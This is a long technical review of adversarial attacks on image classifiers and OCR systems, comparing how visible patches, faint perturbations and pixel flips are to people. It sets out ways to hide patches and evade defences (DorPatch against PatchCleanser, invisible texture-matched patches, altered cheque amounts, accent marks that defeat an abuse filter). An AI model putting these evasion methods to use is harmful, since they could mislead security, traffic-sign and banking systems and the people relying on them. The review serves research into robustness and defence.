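A single pixel is the smallest possible replacement patch. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, found that changing one pixel was enough to change the label of 67.97% of test images from CIFAR-10, which are only 32 by 32 pixels, and 16.04% of those from ImageNet, which are larger.

One pixel is about 0.1% of a 32 by 32 image. By the linear estimate, changing it by the full 255 levels should have no more effect than changing every pixel by a quarter of a level. One-pixel attacks work as often as they do because the attacker can search for an unusually influential pixel.

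Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, reviewed 32 studies and wrote that the attack misleads a classifier "without producing perceptible changes to the image". A test on people contradicts this, at least for small images. Park, Yeon and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks Imperceptible to Humans in Visual Recognition*, gave 107 participants a basic introduction to adversarial attacks, then showed them 105 CIFAR-10 images and asked whether each appeared to be an adversarial example.

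They were suspicious of 11.46% of the untouched images and 42.74% of the images with one changed pixel. After the same correction for guessing as before, this means they noticed the changed pixel about 35% of the time.

The low resolution probably made the changed pixel easier to notice. Viewers usually see such a small picture enlarged, and at ten times its original width, one pixel becomes a block of 10 by 10 screen pixels. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels shown at the same overall size, a single pixel would cover about a fiftieth of that area. It would be harder to see, but the ImageNet results suggest that it would also fool the classifier less often.

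Park and colleagues also tested an attack that alters many pixels slightly. It picks a pixel at random, finds the others with nearly the same colour and gives them all a new, similar colour. Participants judged between 72.34% and 82.68% of these images to be normal, depending on the settings. After the correction for guessing, they noticed between about 7% and 18% of the changes, compared with 35% for a single pixel. The attack fooled the classifier in 40.94% of attempts, compared with 11.40% for the one-pixel attack.

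These results fit the argument well, since the wider, weaker change was both harder to notice and more successful. The researchers also found that changing more pixels helped the attack more than changing each pixel by a larger amount. But the success rates were not equal, and the researchers put the one-pixel attack at a disadvantage by limiting it to 100 attempts per image, when its inventors had allowed 40,000.

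### Why the percentages disagree

The studies asked people different questions, and this makes their percentages hard to compare.

| Study | What people looked for | Type of change | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Unnatural images | Replacement patch | 81.0% |
| Duan and colleagues | Unnatural images | 16/255 on the object | 22.7% |
| Luo and colleagues | Synthetic patches | Brown's patch | 93.6% |
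| Luo and colleagues | Synthetic patches | Inconspicuous patch | 37.0% |
| Redgrave and Czajka | Perturbed images | 8/255 on the whole image | Over 80% |
| Park and colleagues | Adversarial examples | One pixel | 42.7% |

People flagged over 80% of the images with a change of 8/255 but only 22.7% of those with a change of 16/255. These rates don't show that a stronger change is harder to notice, because the tests differed in other ways. The participants who saw the weaker change had studied examples and were looking for perturbations, while those who saw the stronger change were only judging whether a picture looked natural. The weaker change also covered smooth backgrounds, while the stronger one stayed on the object. Duan and colleagues, who tested the stronger change, mixed the perturbed images with others that had obvious patches, which may have made faint grain look natural by comparison.

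Comparing a figure for patches from one study with a figure for perturbations from another could therefore support almost any conclusion. Comparisons within a study are safer because the same kind of participants answered the same question. Of the four studies in the table, only Duan and colleagues' study compares a replacement patch with an additive perturbation this way.

All four studies also told people to judge the images. Someone scrolling through photographs hasn't been told to do this, and often nobody inspects the image. The percentages are better read as how often people can notice a change when they try.

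Many researchers have not tested their claims on people. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues) lists 48 papers on physical attacks published between 2016 and 2022. Twenty claim that their attacks look natural or stealthy, but only five report a test with human participants. The PS-GAN paper made the claim without such a test, and people later spotted PS-GAN patches in 89.90% of images. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers on attacks in general and found that 27 used ℓp norms, half of them because other papers had done so.

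### Comparisons at equal success

*Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal, 2021) comes closest to comparing attacks with equal success rates. The researchers altered photographs of faces so that a recognition system would no longer match two pictures of the same person. Three of the attacks they tested, NES, Bandits and Square, each succeeded 99.8% of the time.

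For each attack, 110 people looked at a mixture of altered and untouched faces, after seeing one example of each. Eleven people judged each image, and the researchers recorded whether the majority was right.

| Attack | Success rate | Average size of change (ℓ2) | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 99.8% | 6.7 | 54% |
| NES | 99.8% | 5.9 | 60% |
| Square | 99.8% | 15.0 | 97% |

Three attacks with the same success rate ranged from almost unnoticeable to obvious. Bandits made larger changes than NES, but people did no better at spotting them. With only 100 images per attack, though, a difference of six points could be chance. The majority votes make individuals look more accurate than they were. If eleven people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time.

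The study shows that equally successful attacks can differ greatly in visibility, but it doesn't show that area is the cause. The researchers did not deliberately vary the area, and Square's changes were more than twice as large as those of the other attacks. Square made the largest change allowed on every image, while other attacks could stop as soon as they succeeded. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues also observed that changes seemed easier to see on brightly lit faces with large areas of skin, as texture masking would predict.

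The experiment in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* varied the altered area while holding the attack's success constant. For each of 80 photographs, the researchers made one adversarial example by changing the whole image and another by using a mask that favoured complex areas. Both versions had to make the classifier give the chosen label with 99% certainty. The researchers tested the images on 35 people. This design suits the question better than the others, but the mask changed the texture of the altered area as well as its size. If people found one version harder to spot, either difference could be the reason.

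None of these studies varied area and amplitude while keeping the success rate and texture the same. A suitable experiment would use one model, one goal and one set of photographs. For each size of region, researchers would find the smallest change that fooled the model in, say, half of attempts. They would place regions of every size on similar texture, mix the results with an equal number of untouched photographs and show them to people one at a time. The linear estimate and the visibility thresholds together predict that people would notice the small regions most often. This prediction is much less certain for regions covering a third of the image or more, because the extra amplitude needed is small enough for texture to hide.

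## What visible patches gain and hidden patches give up

People generally notice a small patch more easily than a faint perturbation, but an attacker may accept that because a visible patch can work in scenes its maker has never seen, on models its maker can't inspect, and after printing and photographing have degraded it. Researchers have also made patches that are much harder to notice, but each gives up some of these advantages.

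### One sticker for many scenes

In 2017, Brown and colleagues placed a printed sticker near a banana, and the output of the classifier VGG16 changed from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%. They had trained the sticker on random photographs rather than pictures of that scene, so anyone could print the same file and use it elsewhere.

The researchers had used VGG16 as one of five classifiers in training, so this was a white-box attack. One demonstration can't show how often the sticker works, so they also pasted patches at random positions in 400 photographs, repeating the test with different patch sizes. They also trained patches on four classifiers and tested them on the fifth. The trained patches worked far better than an ordinary picture of a toaster pasted in the same way. Results were weaker outside the laboratory, where a printed patch had some effect on another developer's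 phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

Brown and colleagues think patches exploit how classification works. A photograph may show several objects, but a classifier gives it a single label, so the network has to learn which object stands out most. A patch can stand out to the network more than any real object does.

In *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* (2018), Hayes made toaster patches by the same method and reported their success rates at four sizes, with a target confidence of 90%.

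| Share of the image | VGG-19 | ResNet-101 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55.1% | 29.6% | 19.8% |
| 5% | 68.4% | 55.6% | 67.8% |
| 10% | 91.0% | 88.2% | 80.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A reusable patch therefore had to cover about a tenth of the picture to work reliably on these older classifiers. Fendley and colleagues similarly found in 2020 that success dropped sharply when patches were narrower than 30% of the image's side, or covered less than 9% of its area.

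Hayes also tested patches made with Karmon's method, each fitted to one photograph and one position. Covering 2% of the image, they succeeded in 57% to 71% of attempts, compared with 20% to 55% for the toaster patch. The comparison is rough because the target labels differed, but it suggests that a reusable patch has to be larger.

### Noise and compression

Phones and websites routinely store photographs as JPEG files, which save space by discarding fine detail and could remove a faint perturbation in the process. Bailey and colleagues tested how well their attacks on the vision-language model LLaVA survived compression and random noise. They took images that made the model reply with a fixed sentence, then added noise to some copies and compressed others to various qualities.

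The patches trained to work in random positions held up best against noise and compression, and still worked when both were heavy. Among the whole-image perturbations, those with a larger ε survived noise better.

A person can still make out the text and objects in these moving patches when the picture is noisy or compressed, and Bailey and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the same large features. Strong colours alone don't explain the difference between moving and fixed patches, because patches trained for one fixed position could also use any colours. Training in random positions probably discourages patterns that depend on exact pixel alignment, and noise and compression damage such patterns most.

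Some of this robustness may come from size, however, since the moving patches that worked covered more than half of the image. Bailey and colleagues call these tests preliminary. They used only a small set of instructions and had not trained any of the images to survive noise or compression. An attacker could train a faint perturbation to survive both, using the averaging method of Athalye and colleagues, but would probably need a larger ε.

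### Printing, lighting and viewpoint

Printing, scene lighting and the camera lens can all alter a patch before it reaches the model. In *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, Shao (2023) simulated some of these effects one at a time, using patches that covered about 10% of each photograph. An ordinary patch with a full range of colours fooled the classifier ResNet50 in 89.4% of attempts.

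Shifting every colour value in the patch by the same amount, as a change in lighting might, left the success rate at 90.8%. Random colour errors of up to 20%, simulating an inaccurate printer, reduced it to 83.3%, and a slight blur reduced it to 47.8%. An even change in lighting seems to matter much less than poor focus. Real lighting is less even, since a shadow may cover half of a patch and a coloured lamp affects red, green and blue differently.

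Distance weakens a patch by shrinking it in the picture. If the camera moves twice as far away without zooming in, a patch that filled 10% of the picture fills only 2.5%. On ResNet-101, Hayes measured 88% success for patches covering 10% of the image and 30% for those covering 2%, so moving the camera back could turn a reliable patch into one that usually fails. Angle also matters, and Brown and colleagues advised readers who printed their sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

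He, Ma and colleagues ran the most systematic test with printed patches in *DorPatch* (2024). They printed two photographs of street signs, stuck them to a wall and added printed patches that covered 12% of the image. They filmed the signs under different lighting, from angles of up to 30 degrees and from distances of 0.4 and 0.7 metres, then ran a classifier on 1,000 frames. The classifier labelled every frame correctly without a patch, but a square patch made by Bai's method fooled it in 84% of frames.

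He and colleagues combined all the conditions into one figure, so readers can't separate the effect of lighting from that of angle. The patches only had to cause a wrong label, not a specific one. Both distances were also short, whereas a driver or a security camera would usually see a sign from much further away.

### Whether anyone looks

Brown and colleagues argue that many attackers needn't worry about their patches being seen, because many systems process images without a person checking each one. Even people who notice a patch may not realise its purpose and may think it is "a form of art". Hayes adds that viewers may mistake a small patch for natural damage or noise in the image.

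The first argument is sound where nobody inspects the images. It is weaker where people also watch, as when a guard monitors the camera feed. Shao cites security as a case where an attacker would want a less visible patch.

The argument that people will mistake a patch for art or damage is a plausible guess, but neither Brown and colleagues nor Hayes tested it on people. The studies in the previous section can't settle it, because their participants were told to look for something unnatural or altered. A person can also stop an attack without recognising it. For example, a shopkeeper who takes a sticker for vandalism may still peel it off.

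An attacker can reduce that risk by making the patch look innocent. Brown and colleagues made one shaped like a peace sign, with colours close to tie-dye, and found that it kept much of its power to fool models. People would easily see it on a wall, but few would wonder why it was there.

### Whether software can find the patch

Software can easily find some visible patches even when no person inspects the images. Hayes's method starts with a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the classifier's output. In an ordinary photograph the influential pixels are scattered, but a patch produces a dense cluster of them. The method blacks out dense clusters and runs the classifier again.

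The table gives the results for toaster patches on VGG-19. The last column is for a second program, which received the location of the patch and filled in that area from the surrounding pixels.

| Share of the image | Corrected when software had to find the patch | Corrected when software knew the location |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95.9% | 97.1% |
| 5% | 76.1% | 92.1% |
| 10% | 53.8% | 88.7% |
| 25% | 9.0% | 66.2% |

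Making a patch larger helps people to see it, but it made this software less effective. Part of the reason is that a large patch hides more of the photograph. But the second program still corrected two thirds of the images with the largest patches, so the hidden content can't explain most of the failures. (The two programs also repaired the images differently, so the comparison isn't exact.)

The software also had trouble with weak attacks, which leave a weaker signal on the saliency map. It corrected 98% of the images when a patch covering 2% of the image had been trained to produce a chosen label with high confidence, but only 63% when the attacker had stopped training the patch as soon as the model gave a wrong label.

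Searching for patches can also make a model less accurate on clean images, which contain no patch. Hayes's software caused errors on 12% of them, which lowered VGG-19's accuracy from 74.2% to 65.4%. Anyone who uses it has to accept those errors even if no attack ever happens.

Dutta and Zhang later tested Brown's patch against six defences, including Hayes's, with ResNet-50 as the target. Without a defence, the patch made the classifier answer "toaster" in 99.1% of attempts. It succeeded in less than 3% of attempts against three of the defences, and in between 33% and 47% against the others. The attacks took no account of the defences, so an attacker who knew about them might do better. Still, such software can stop a visible patch even when no person is there to notice it.

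### Larger and fainter patches

Letting the scene show through a patch can make it less obvious. Fendley and colleagues trained semi-transparent patches with sides 40% to 50% as long as the image's. They compared each with a smaller opaque patch with the same total opacity. For example, a patch with an average opacity of one quarter has the same total opacity as an opaque patch half as wide.

The larger, fainter patches performed better overall on 512 new photographs. This agrees with the earlier evidence that spreading the same total change over more of the image makes an attack stronger. People may not find these patches harder to notice, though, because a larger patch is also more likely to attract attention. Fendley and colleagues acknowledge that their opacity score does not measure human perception.

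Shao kept the patch opaque but made it pale. Training pushed its colours towards white, the colour of unprinted paper, and so narrowed its range of brightness. The table shows how added colour errors or blur affected patches of the same size.

| Range of brightness | Success, unaltered | Colour errors of up to 20% | Slight blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full range | 89.4% | 83.3% | 47.8% |
| 35% of the range | 89.5% | 67.2% | 22.7% |
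| 24% of the range | 74.2% | 27.3% | 10.1% |

In a clean image file, the patch limited to 35% of the colour range worked as well as the vivid one. When Shao simulated a poor printer's colour errors or an out-of-focus lens, the paler patch did much worse. An attacker can therefore do without strong colours on a computer but may need them in print. The test with colour errors probably exaggerates the difference, though, because Shao made each error a percentage of the original value. Pale colours have high values, so the pale patches received larger errors.

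An attacker can recover some of the lost success rate by enlarging the patch. Shao stretched the palest patch from 10% to 25% of the image without retraining it, and its success rate rose from 74.2% to 88.4%. The attacker can also photograph the intended location and shift the whole patch's colour towards the average colour there. An even shift had little effect on the success rate in the simulations, so an attacker can recolour one trained patch for different places.

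Shao printed these patches and photographed them in daylight and under warm indoor lamps, but gives only examples and no success rate. In these examples, the pale patch was still less noticeable than a vivid one, though Shao notes that it stood out more in print than on a screen.

### Patches in several pieces

Hayes also found that attackers could get around his own software by scattering the changed pixels, which then don't form the dense cluster it looks for. The attacker still changed only 2% of the pixels. The software corrected 98.0% of the images when those pixels all lay in one small block, 73.3% when they came from a tenth of the image, and 4.6% when they came from anywhere in it.

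He and colleagues used the same weakness against PatchCleanser, a more recent defence with a mathematical guarantee. PatchCleanser blanks out one part of the image, runs the classifier, and repeats this with the blank area in other positions. If the answers differ, it blanks out a second area in each copy and compares the answers again. At least one blank area completely covers a compact patch, so the patch can't affect every copy. If every copy gets the same label with two areas blanked out, PatchCleanser certifies that no patch of the expected size could have changed the answer.

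DorPatch divides the patch into pieces and distributes them across the image, so no single blank area can cover them all. It also hides random parts of the image during training so that the remaining pieces learn to fool the classifier without the hidden ones.

The tests used 1,000 photographs and patches that covered 12% of the image. PatchCleanser restored the classifier's accuracy from 0% to 81.6% against compact patches made by Karmon's method, but accuracy stayed at about 1% against DorPatch. PatchCleanser also certified the wrong label for 75.8% of the DorPatch images. The guarantee was still mathematically correct, but it covered only compact patches, and a user who saw the certificate would trust a wrong answer.

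Spreading the pieces was not enough by itself to defeat the PatchCleanser defense. With patches covering 3% of the image, accuracy under PatchCleanser was about 10% for the full method, but between 87% and 90% when He and colleagues left out the training with hidden parts.

PatchCleanser could use more blank areas at once, but the number of classifier runs grows very quickly. With its usual 36 positions, a full check takes up to 630 runs for one area, about 198,000 for two and 25 million for three. When He and colleagues tried a shortened check with two areas, accuracy against the 3% patches rose only to about 16%.

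DorPatch is also meant to be hard to notice. Its training favours busy parts of the image and changes that look like smooth shading or edges. When printed, the pieces looked like green stains near the rim of a street sign. As evidence that people would overlook them, He and colleagues offer example pictures and a classifier's attention maps, which they use as a substitute for human attention. This evidence is weak because people and classifiers can respond to quite different things in the same image.

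### The invisible patch

Dutta and Zhang fitted the patch to a single photograph and tested the result on people. Their method first looks for a good position. Some parts of a photograph matter more than others to the classifier's answer, and a small change there may be enough. These parts often show the main object, however, which people also look at. Busy texture can hide large changes, but the classifier may hardly use it. The method therefore gives each possible position a score:

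score = the sum, over the pixels in the patch, of (importance to the model ÷ sensitivity of the eye).

The method estimates each pixel's importance from the classifier's internal responses and divides it by an estimate of sensitivity, which is low where neighbouring pixels vary a lot, as in grass or fur. Suppose a pixel on a smooth face has an importance of 0.8 and a sensitivity of 1, while a pixel in grass has an importance of 0.4 and a sensitivity of 0.25. The face pixel scores 0.8 and the grass pixel 1.6, so the method ranks the grass pixel higher even though it is half as important to the classifier.

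To keep the patch away from outlines, the method measures variation horizontally and vertically and uses the smaller value. A vertical edge varies strongly from left to right but barely from top to bottom, so it counts as smooth and the method tends to avoid it.

Training starts from the photograph's own pixels and makes each one lighter or darker by scaling its red, green and blue values together, which keeps its base colour. A brown pixel with values 120, 80 and 40 might become 132, 88 and 44, a slightly lighter brown. Ordinary methods change each colour separately and could turn the same pixel green or pink. When Dutta and Zhang replaced their colour rule with an ordinary one, the attack succeeded slightly more often but the patch was much easier to see. They credit their own rule with most of the patch's invisibility.

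Patches covering 14% of the image made each of four classifiers label it "toaster" in at least 99% of attempts. All four classifiers used designs from 2021 or earlier.

For the test on people, Dutta and Zhang recruited 28 participants with a background in machine learning, 82% of whom already knew about adversarial examples. Each participant saw 20 altered images, each beside its original. Ten had the new patch, and the other ten had a bounded patch, made by projected gradient descent inside a mask, with a limit of 16/255. Participants could choose the left image, the right image, both or neither as adversarial.

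Participants picked out the new patch in 4.2% of cases and the bounded patch in 94.5%, or about 12 and 265 correct answers out of 280 judgements each. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and the conditions favoured the participants, who were trained observers with the original image in front of them.

The study was small, and each participant saw only ten examples of the new patch. Half of the pairs contained an obvious patch, which may have taught people to expect obvious changes and to answer "both clean" when they saw none. But this is unlikely to explain most of the 90-percentage-point difference.

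These results show that a patch need not be conspicuous. They also show again that a limit on how much each pixel can change is a poor measure of visibility. Nearly everyone saw the bounded patch, which could change each value by at most 16 levels, but hardly anyone saw the new patch, which had no fixed limit. On ResNet-50, the two succeeded about equally often (97.8% and 99.5%).

The results are consistent with the argument that a smaller area needs larger changes. When Dutta and Zhang reduced the patch from 14% to 2% of the image, its success rate fell from 99.4% to 72.2%, and the patch became easier to see. The linear estimate helps explain why 14% was enough. A block of that size needs changes about seven times as large as a whole-image perturbation. Dutta and Zhang used ordinary classifiers, which are easy to fool. If a change of one level across the whole image would fool such a classifier,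 the block needs about seven levels, which busy texture can hide. Against a model that is fooled only by whole-image changes of four or eight levels, the same block would need about 28 or 57 levels and would be much harder to hide.

The new patch also got past the six software defences that had often stopped Brown's patch, succeeding in 78.6% to 100% of attempts. The bounded patch succeeded at least 68% of the time against five of the six, even though people had spotted it almost every time. The defences evidently respond to different features than people do, so either can miss a patch that the other easily detects.

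Many of these defences assume that a patch attracts the classifier's attention. With the new patch, the point of highest attention lay outside the patch in about 70% of images, whereas a point chosen at random would lie outside a patch of that size 86% of the time. Even so, a program that searches only around the point of highest attention would usually look in the wrong place.

### What the hidden patches give up

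An attacker has to know the background before making a patch to match it. Semi-transparent and pale patches are faint wherever they are placed, so they can be reused. DorPatch and the invisible patch are harder to notice in their makers' examples because training fits each of them to one image.

| Patch | Needs the target model's weights | Made for one image | Tested in print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown's patch | Not always | No | Yes |
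| Semi-transparent patch | Yes, as tested | No | No |
| Brightness-restricted patch | No, but trained on a model of the same design | No | Yes, as examples |
| DorPatch | Yes, to work reliably | Yes, by default | Yes, on two flat signs |
| Invisible patch | Yes, or many queries | Yes | Only a version that began as a sticker |

To measure how much DorPatch depends on a classifier's weights, He and colleagues made patches on one classifier and tried them on another, where 45.3% still caused a wrong label. They suggest that the training fits the patch too closely to the first model. They also describe how to train one DorPatch for many images, but their main tests use a new patch for each. A DorPatch can be printed, but someone has to cut out the pieces and keep them in the right arrangement. Preparing and attaching one took about 30 minutes, compared with 5 for a single square patch.

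Dutta and Zhang adapted their patch for an attacker without access to the model's weights. The attacker starts the patch on a substitute model, then improves it with up to 12,000 queries to the target. These patches caused a wrong label in 89% to 97% of attempts on five classifiers. However, the attacker can't choose which wrong label the model gives, and a system that limits or monitors queries could block the attack. The patches also tended to differ more from the original image, as measured by the perceptual metric LPIPS, than those made with full access. Dutta and Zhang did not report testing them on people.

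Their printed patches caused a wrong label in 70% of attempts, on photographs of five kinds of object from various viewpoints. But these patches started from a picture of a sticker rather than the pixels of the scene, so a person could presumably see them. A printed version of the invisible patch would have to match the colours of the surrounding surface almost exactly, even as the light changed.

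## Why text is hard to perturb, on paper and on screen

A photograph has texture, mid-range colours and details that an attacker can change without changing what the picture shows. A page of text has very little of this. It consists of thin dark strokes on a flat, nearly white background, and a single stroke can determine which word is written. Computers usually read such a page with OCR (optical character recognition), which converts an image of text into text. Many OCR programs begin by turning every pixel black or white.

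An attacker faces four difficulties, though none of them stops every attack: the background has no texture to hide noise, white can't be made lighter, large changes damage the letters, and converting the image to black and white erases small changes.

### No texture to hide in

Blank paper has no detail to mask a change. Changes on white become visible at about 6 levels, so a perturbation of up to 8 levels (ε = 8/255) can show anywhere on the paper. Winkler and Süsstrunk's observers looked for noise in the smoothest part of each picture, and a page of text has smooth paper beside every word.

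Chen, Sun and Xu (2020), in *FAWA*, found that the visibility of an attack on white paper depends heavily on how it spreads its changes. They had full access to the weights of Calamari, an open-source OCR program, and tried to make it misread one letter in a word. When the attack changed every altered pixel by the same amount, as ℓ∞ attacks tend to do, it covered the paper in obvious grain. The structural similarity to the original was between 0.65 and 0.77, depending on the font. When the attack could change some pixels more than others, the paper stayed much cleaner, with a similarity between 0.97 and 0.99.

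The edges of letters can partly hide a perturbation. Where black meets white, the simple contrast model described earlier gives a threshold of about 29 levels. That model overestimates how much an edge can hide, but a perturbation should still be harder to notice beside a letter than in the blank space between two lines.

A replacement patch doesn't depend on texture, but it needs open space, and Chen and colleagues point out that dense text leaves none. Putting the patch in the margin may not help either. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018) describes how Tesseract, a widely used OCR program, cuts a page into lines and passes them to its neural network one at a time. When the network processes a sentence, its input usually doesn't include a patch in the margin.

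### White cannot get lighter

A white pixel already has the highest possible value, 255, in all three colours, so an attacker can't make it lighter even if that would help the attack.

Suppose that raising the value would help at half of the white pixels and lowering it would help at the other half. Only the lowering is possible, so the linear estimate gives an effect of

ε × *m* × *d* / 2.

The attacker has to double ε, for example from 4/255 to 8/255, to make up the lost half. On white paper, that raises the change from below the 6-level threshold to above it. Black letters have the same problem, because a value of 0 can't fall.

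This problem doesn't affect replacement patches on average, because they have an average of 127.5 levels of room for change whatever the original colour. It is also smaller on real paper, which rarely scans or photographs as pure white. A pixel value of 245 can rise by 10, which is enough for any change within a limit of 8/255. Pages that software draws directly, such as screenshots, are more likely to have a background of exactly 255.

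In one example, Chen and colleagues made Calamari read the "a" in "parts" as an "o", first on a white background and then on grey, to show how much the background matters. The average squared change per pixel was 55.82 on white and 15.47 on grey, which is 72% less. Squaring exaggerates the difference, since the typical change fell by roughly half, from about 7.5 levels to 3.9.

Chen and colleagues attribute the reduction to lower contrast, because a letter that stands out less is easier to overwrite. But a grey background also lets the attacker make pixels either lighter or darker, which could explain the result too, and a test on one word can't distinguish between the two explanations. Grey letters on white paper would be a useful comparison, since the contrast is low but the background can't be lightened.

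### Letter strokes carry the meaning

A picture of a panda still shows a panda after an attacker paints over the ear, but changing one letter can turn a word into a different one, such as "hire" into "fire". Song and Shmatikov note that two images can be almost identical pixel by pixel and still show words with very different meanings. An attacker who redraws the "h" as an "f" hasn't fooled the OCR program, because a person would also read "fire". Sharif and colleagues' edited digits misled people in the same way.

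An attacker also can't easily avoid changing the letters themselves. In another test, Chen and colleagues confined their changes to a region about 10 pixels to the right of the target letter. The squared change had to be about 18 times as large, and the success rate still fell from 100% to between 36% and 45% in four fonts, and to 83% in Courier. The pixels that most affect the program's output evidently lie on the letter itself, where a reader is also looking.

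Text is also harder to attack because an OCR program outputs a sequence of characters, while a classifier picks one label. Tesseract chooses each character from about 110 possibilities, and a targeted attack has to get the whole sequence right. The network also uses neighbouring letters to interpret each one. Song and Shmatikov explain that a change that turns "include" into "exclude" may therefore not turn "internally" into "externally". They could not expect an altered word to work when pasted into another document, so each document needed its own changes. This makes a universal perturbation much harder to produce for text than for photographs.

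### Binarisation erases faint changes

Binarisation turns every pixel black or white according to a brightness threshold. With a threshold of 128, the rule for a pixel value *v* is

*b*(*v*) = 255 if *v* is at least 128, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an attacker changes each pixel by 25 levels, about three times the limit of 8/255. White falls from 255 to 230 and black rises from 0 to 25, but binarisation returns them to 255 and 0. To turn a white pixel black or a black pixel white, the attacker would have to change it by 128 levels.

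Printed and scanned letters usually have a thin border of grey pixels, however, and some of these are close to the threshold.

| Pixel | Original | After a change of 25 | Binarised before the change | Binarised after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 255 | 230 | White | White |
| Middle of a stroke | 0 | 25 | Black | Black |
| Light side of an edge | 140 | 115 | White | Black |
| Dark side of an edge | 110 | 135 | Black | White |

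Binarisation therefore removes a faint perturbation from the blank paper and the middle of each stroke, but at the edges it can turn a change of 25 into one of 255. Setting a different threshold for each part of the page would shift these numbers, but the edges would still be weak points.

When Song and Shmatikov gave images made to fool Tesseract to OCRopus, another OCR program, the attack failed. They attribute this to binarisation in OCRopus, which "destroys almost the entire" perturbation. But they had made the images for a program that reads shades of grey. An attacker who expects binarisation can search for pixels to flip instead.

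### Attacking a program that reads shades of grey

The version of Tesseract that Song and Shmatikov attacked in 2018 passed greyscale images to its network, so faint changes could reach it. They had full access to the program and chose 120 pairs of words with opposite meanings and similar spellings, such as "ascend" and "descend". They rendered each word as an image in 16 fonts and altered each image until Tesseract read the opposite word. The attack balanced the size of the change against its effect on the program, with no fixed ε.

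Tesseract read between 97% and 100% of the unaltered words correctly. After the attack, it read between 79% and 97% of them as the chosen antonym, depending on the font. These rates are high for a targeted attack, which must produce every letter of the target word, although the target always looked similar to the original.

The changes were small in total, with an average ℓ2 distance of about 3 on Tesseract's pixel scale of −1 to 1. Flipping a little over two pixels from black to white would produce the same distance, because each flip changes a pixel by 2 and so adds 4 to the sum of squares. The attack spread the change thinly around the letters.

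A thin font can be easy to attack in one program and hard to attack in another. Courier, which has thin strokes, had the lowest success rate in this experiment, but it needed the smallest changes in the later attack on Calamari. Chen and colleagues attributed the small changes to its thin strokes.

Changing one or two words can reverse the meaning of a document. Song and Shmatikov altered an image of an email about troop numbers so that Tesseract read "increase" as "decrease", and they changed the date of a dinner in another email. In the public collection of emails they used, 2,207 of 7,945 messages contained at least one word from their list. Someone who compared the output with the page would see the mistake, but people use OCR to avoid making that comparison.

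Tesseract also rejects images that it measures as too noisy, which limited the attack. It rejected one altered word at an ℓ2 distance of only 2.34, less than the average for successful images. This limit matters most for printed pages, because a change has to be larger to survive printing and scanning. Song and Shmatikov did print an altered image of the word "superiority" that Tesseract read as "inferiority" once scanned, but the noise was plain to see. The distance was 14.3, about five times the usual figure and equal to flipping about 51 pixels. Tesseract rejected most images with changes of that size.

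### Attacking black-and-white images

If a program's input has only black and white pixels, an attacker can't make a faint change, because each pixel either stays as it is or flips completely. In this report's terms, the attacker is placing tiny patches, limited only in how many pixels they cover.

A black dot in the middle of white paper is easy to see. In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) therefore flipped only pixels on the boundary between black and white, where a slightly uneven edge looks like ordinary printing. This took a few more flips than choosing from all the pixels. Their method tries different flips, keeps the most useful one and repeats, using only the program's confidence in its answers and no gradients.

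They tested the method on a newer version of Tesseract with 100 printed four-letter words. An attempt counted only if the program misread the word as another word in the English dictionary. For about half the words, flipping one pixel was enough. This was an easier goal than Song and Shmatikov's, because any other word would do.

Bank cheques were harder to attack because they give the amount in both figures and words. The software reads each with a separate model and flags the cheque if the two amounts differ, so an attacker has to make both models read the same wrong amount. Balkanski and colleagues licensed software that major US banks used for cheques deposited by phone, and fooled it with 19 of 111 cheques (17.1%). In one case, it read a $401 cheque as $701.

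Where the software was most confident in the wrong amount, the attack flipped about 12 pixels in the figures and 15 in the words, on images 1,000 pixels wide. Balkanski and colleagues call such changes "unnoticeable". That is plausible because the changed pixels are so few and all at the edges of letters, but a pixel count doesn't show whether people would notice them. The search took an average of about 1,600 queries for the figures and 8,800 for the words. An outsider who can only deposit cheques couldn't make that many attempts or see the confidence scores.

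Binarisation therefore removes faint perturbations but doesn't make a program robust. A program that works in black and white need not be fragile, though. Balkanski and colleagues proved that simple classifiers exist for which some images withstand many pixel flips. For a digit of 28 by 28 pixels and ten possible labels, their formula gives at least one image per label that withstands about 166 flips. A trained network they tested misread 80% of digits after at most 7. The proof covers only the most robust image for each label, so the gap doesn't reliably show how much better a practical program could be, but it does suggest that training plays a large part in the weakness.

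### Visible marks that people read past

An attacker can also make the change look ordinary instead of hiding it. Chen and colleagues put a grey watermark behind the text and confined the crafted changes to the watermark. They argue that readers ignore watermarks because they are so used to seeing them on documents. In their tests on single letters, the attack succeeded every time, with about 60% less squared change on average than without a watermark.

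That reduction doesn't count the watermark itself, which darkens white paper by about 80 levels and would make the squared change far larger. The attacker accepts that the watermark is visible and relies on readers to think it is normal. Chen and colleagues measured the size of the changes, the success rate and the speed of the attack, none of which shows whether readers become suspicious.

A plain watermark can disrupt OCR without any crafted changes. Calamari read every word correctly on plain paper, but with the watermark its accuracy fell to between 53% and 77% in four fonts and to 7% in Courier. The crafted changes therefore matter for causing a specific error that the attacker has chosen.

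In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) used accent marks instead. They added up to five marks to a short text, such as a dot or a curve above a consonant that never carries one in English. The computer then drew the marked text as an image, so the attacker never edited pixels directly. The marks are visible, but they mostly sit above and below the letters and leave the strokes intact.

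With five marks, the output of TrOCR, a Microsoft OCR model, differed from the text by an average of 12 single-character edits. Boucher and colleagues also passed TrOCR's output to a program that detects abusive comments. The program's accuracy fell from 87.6% to below 50% with two marks, and to 31.8% with five.

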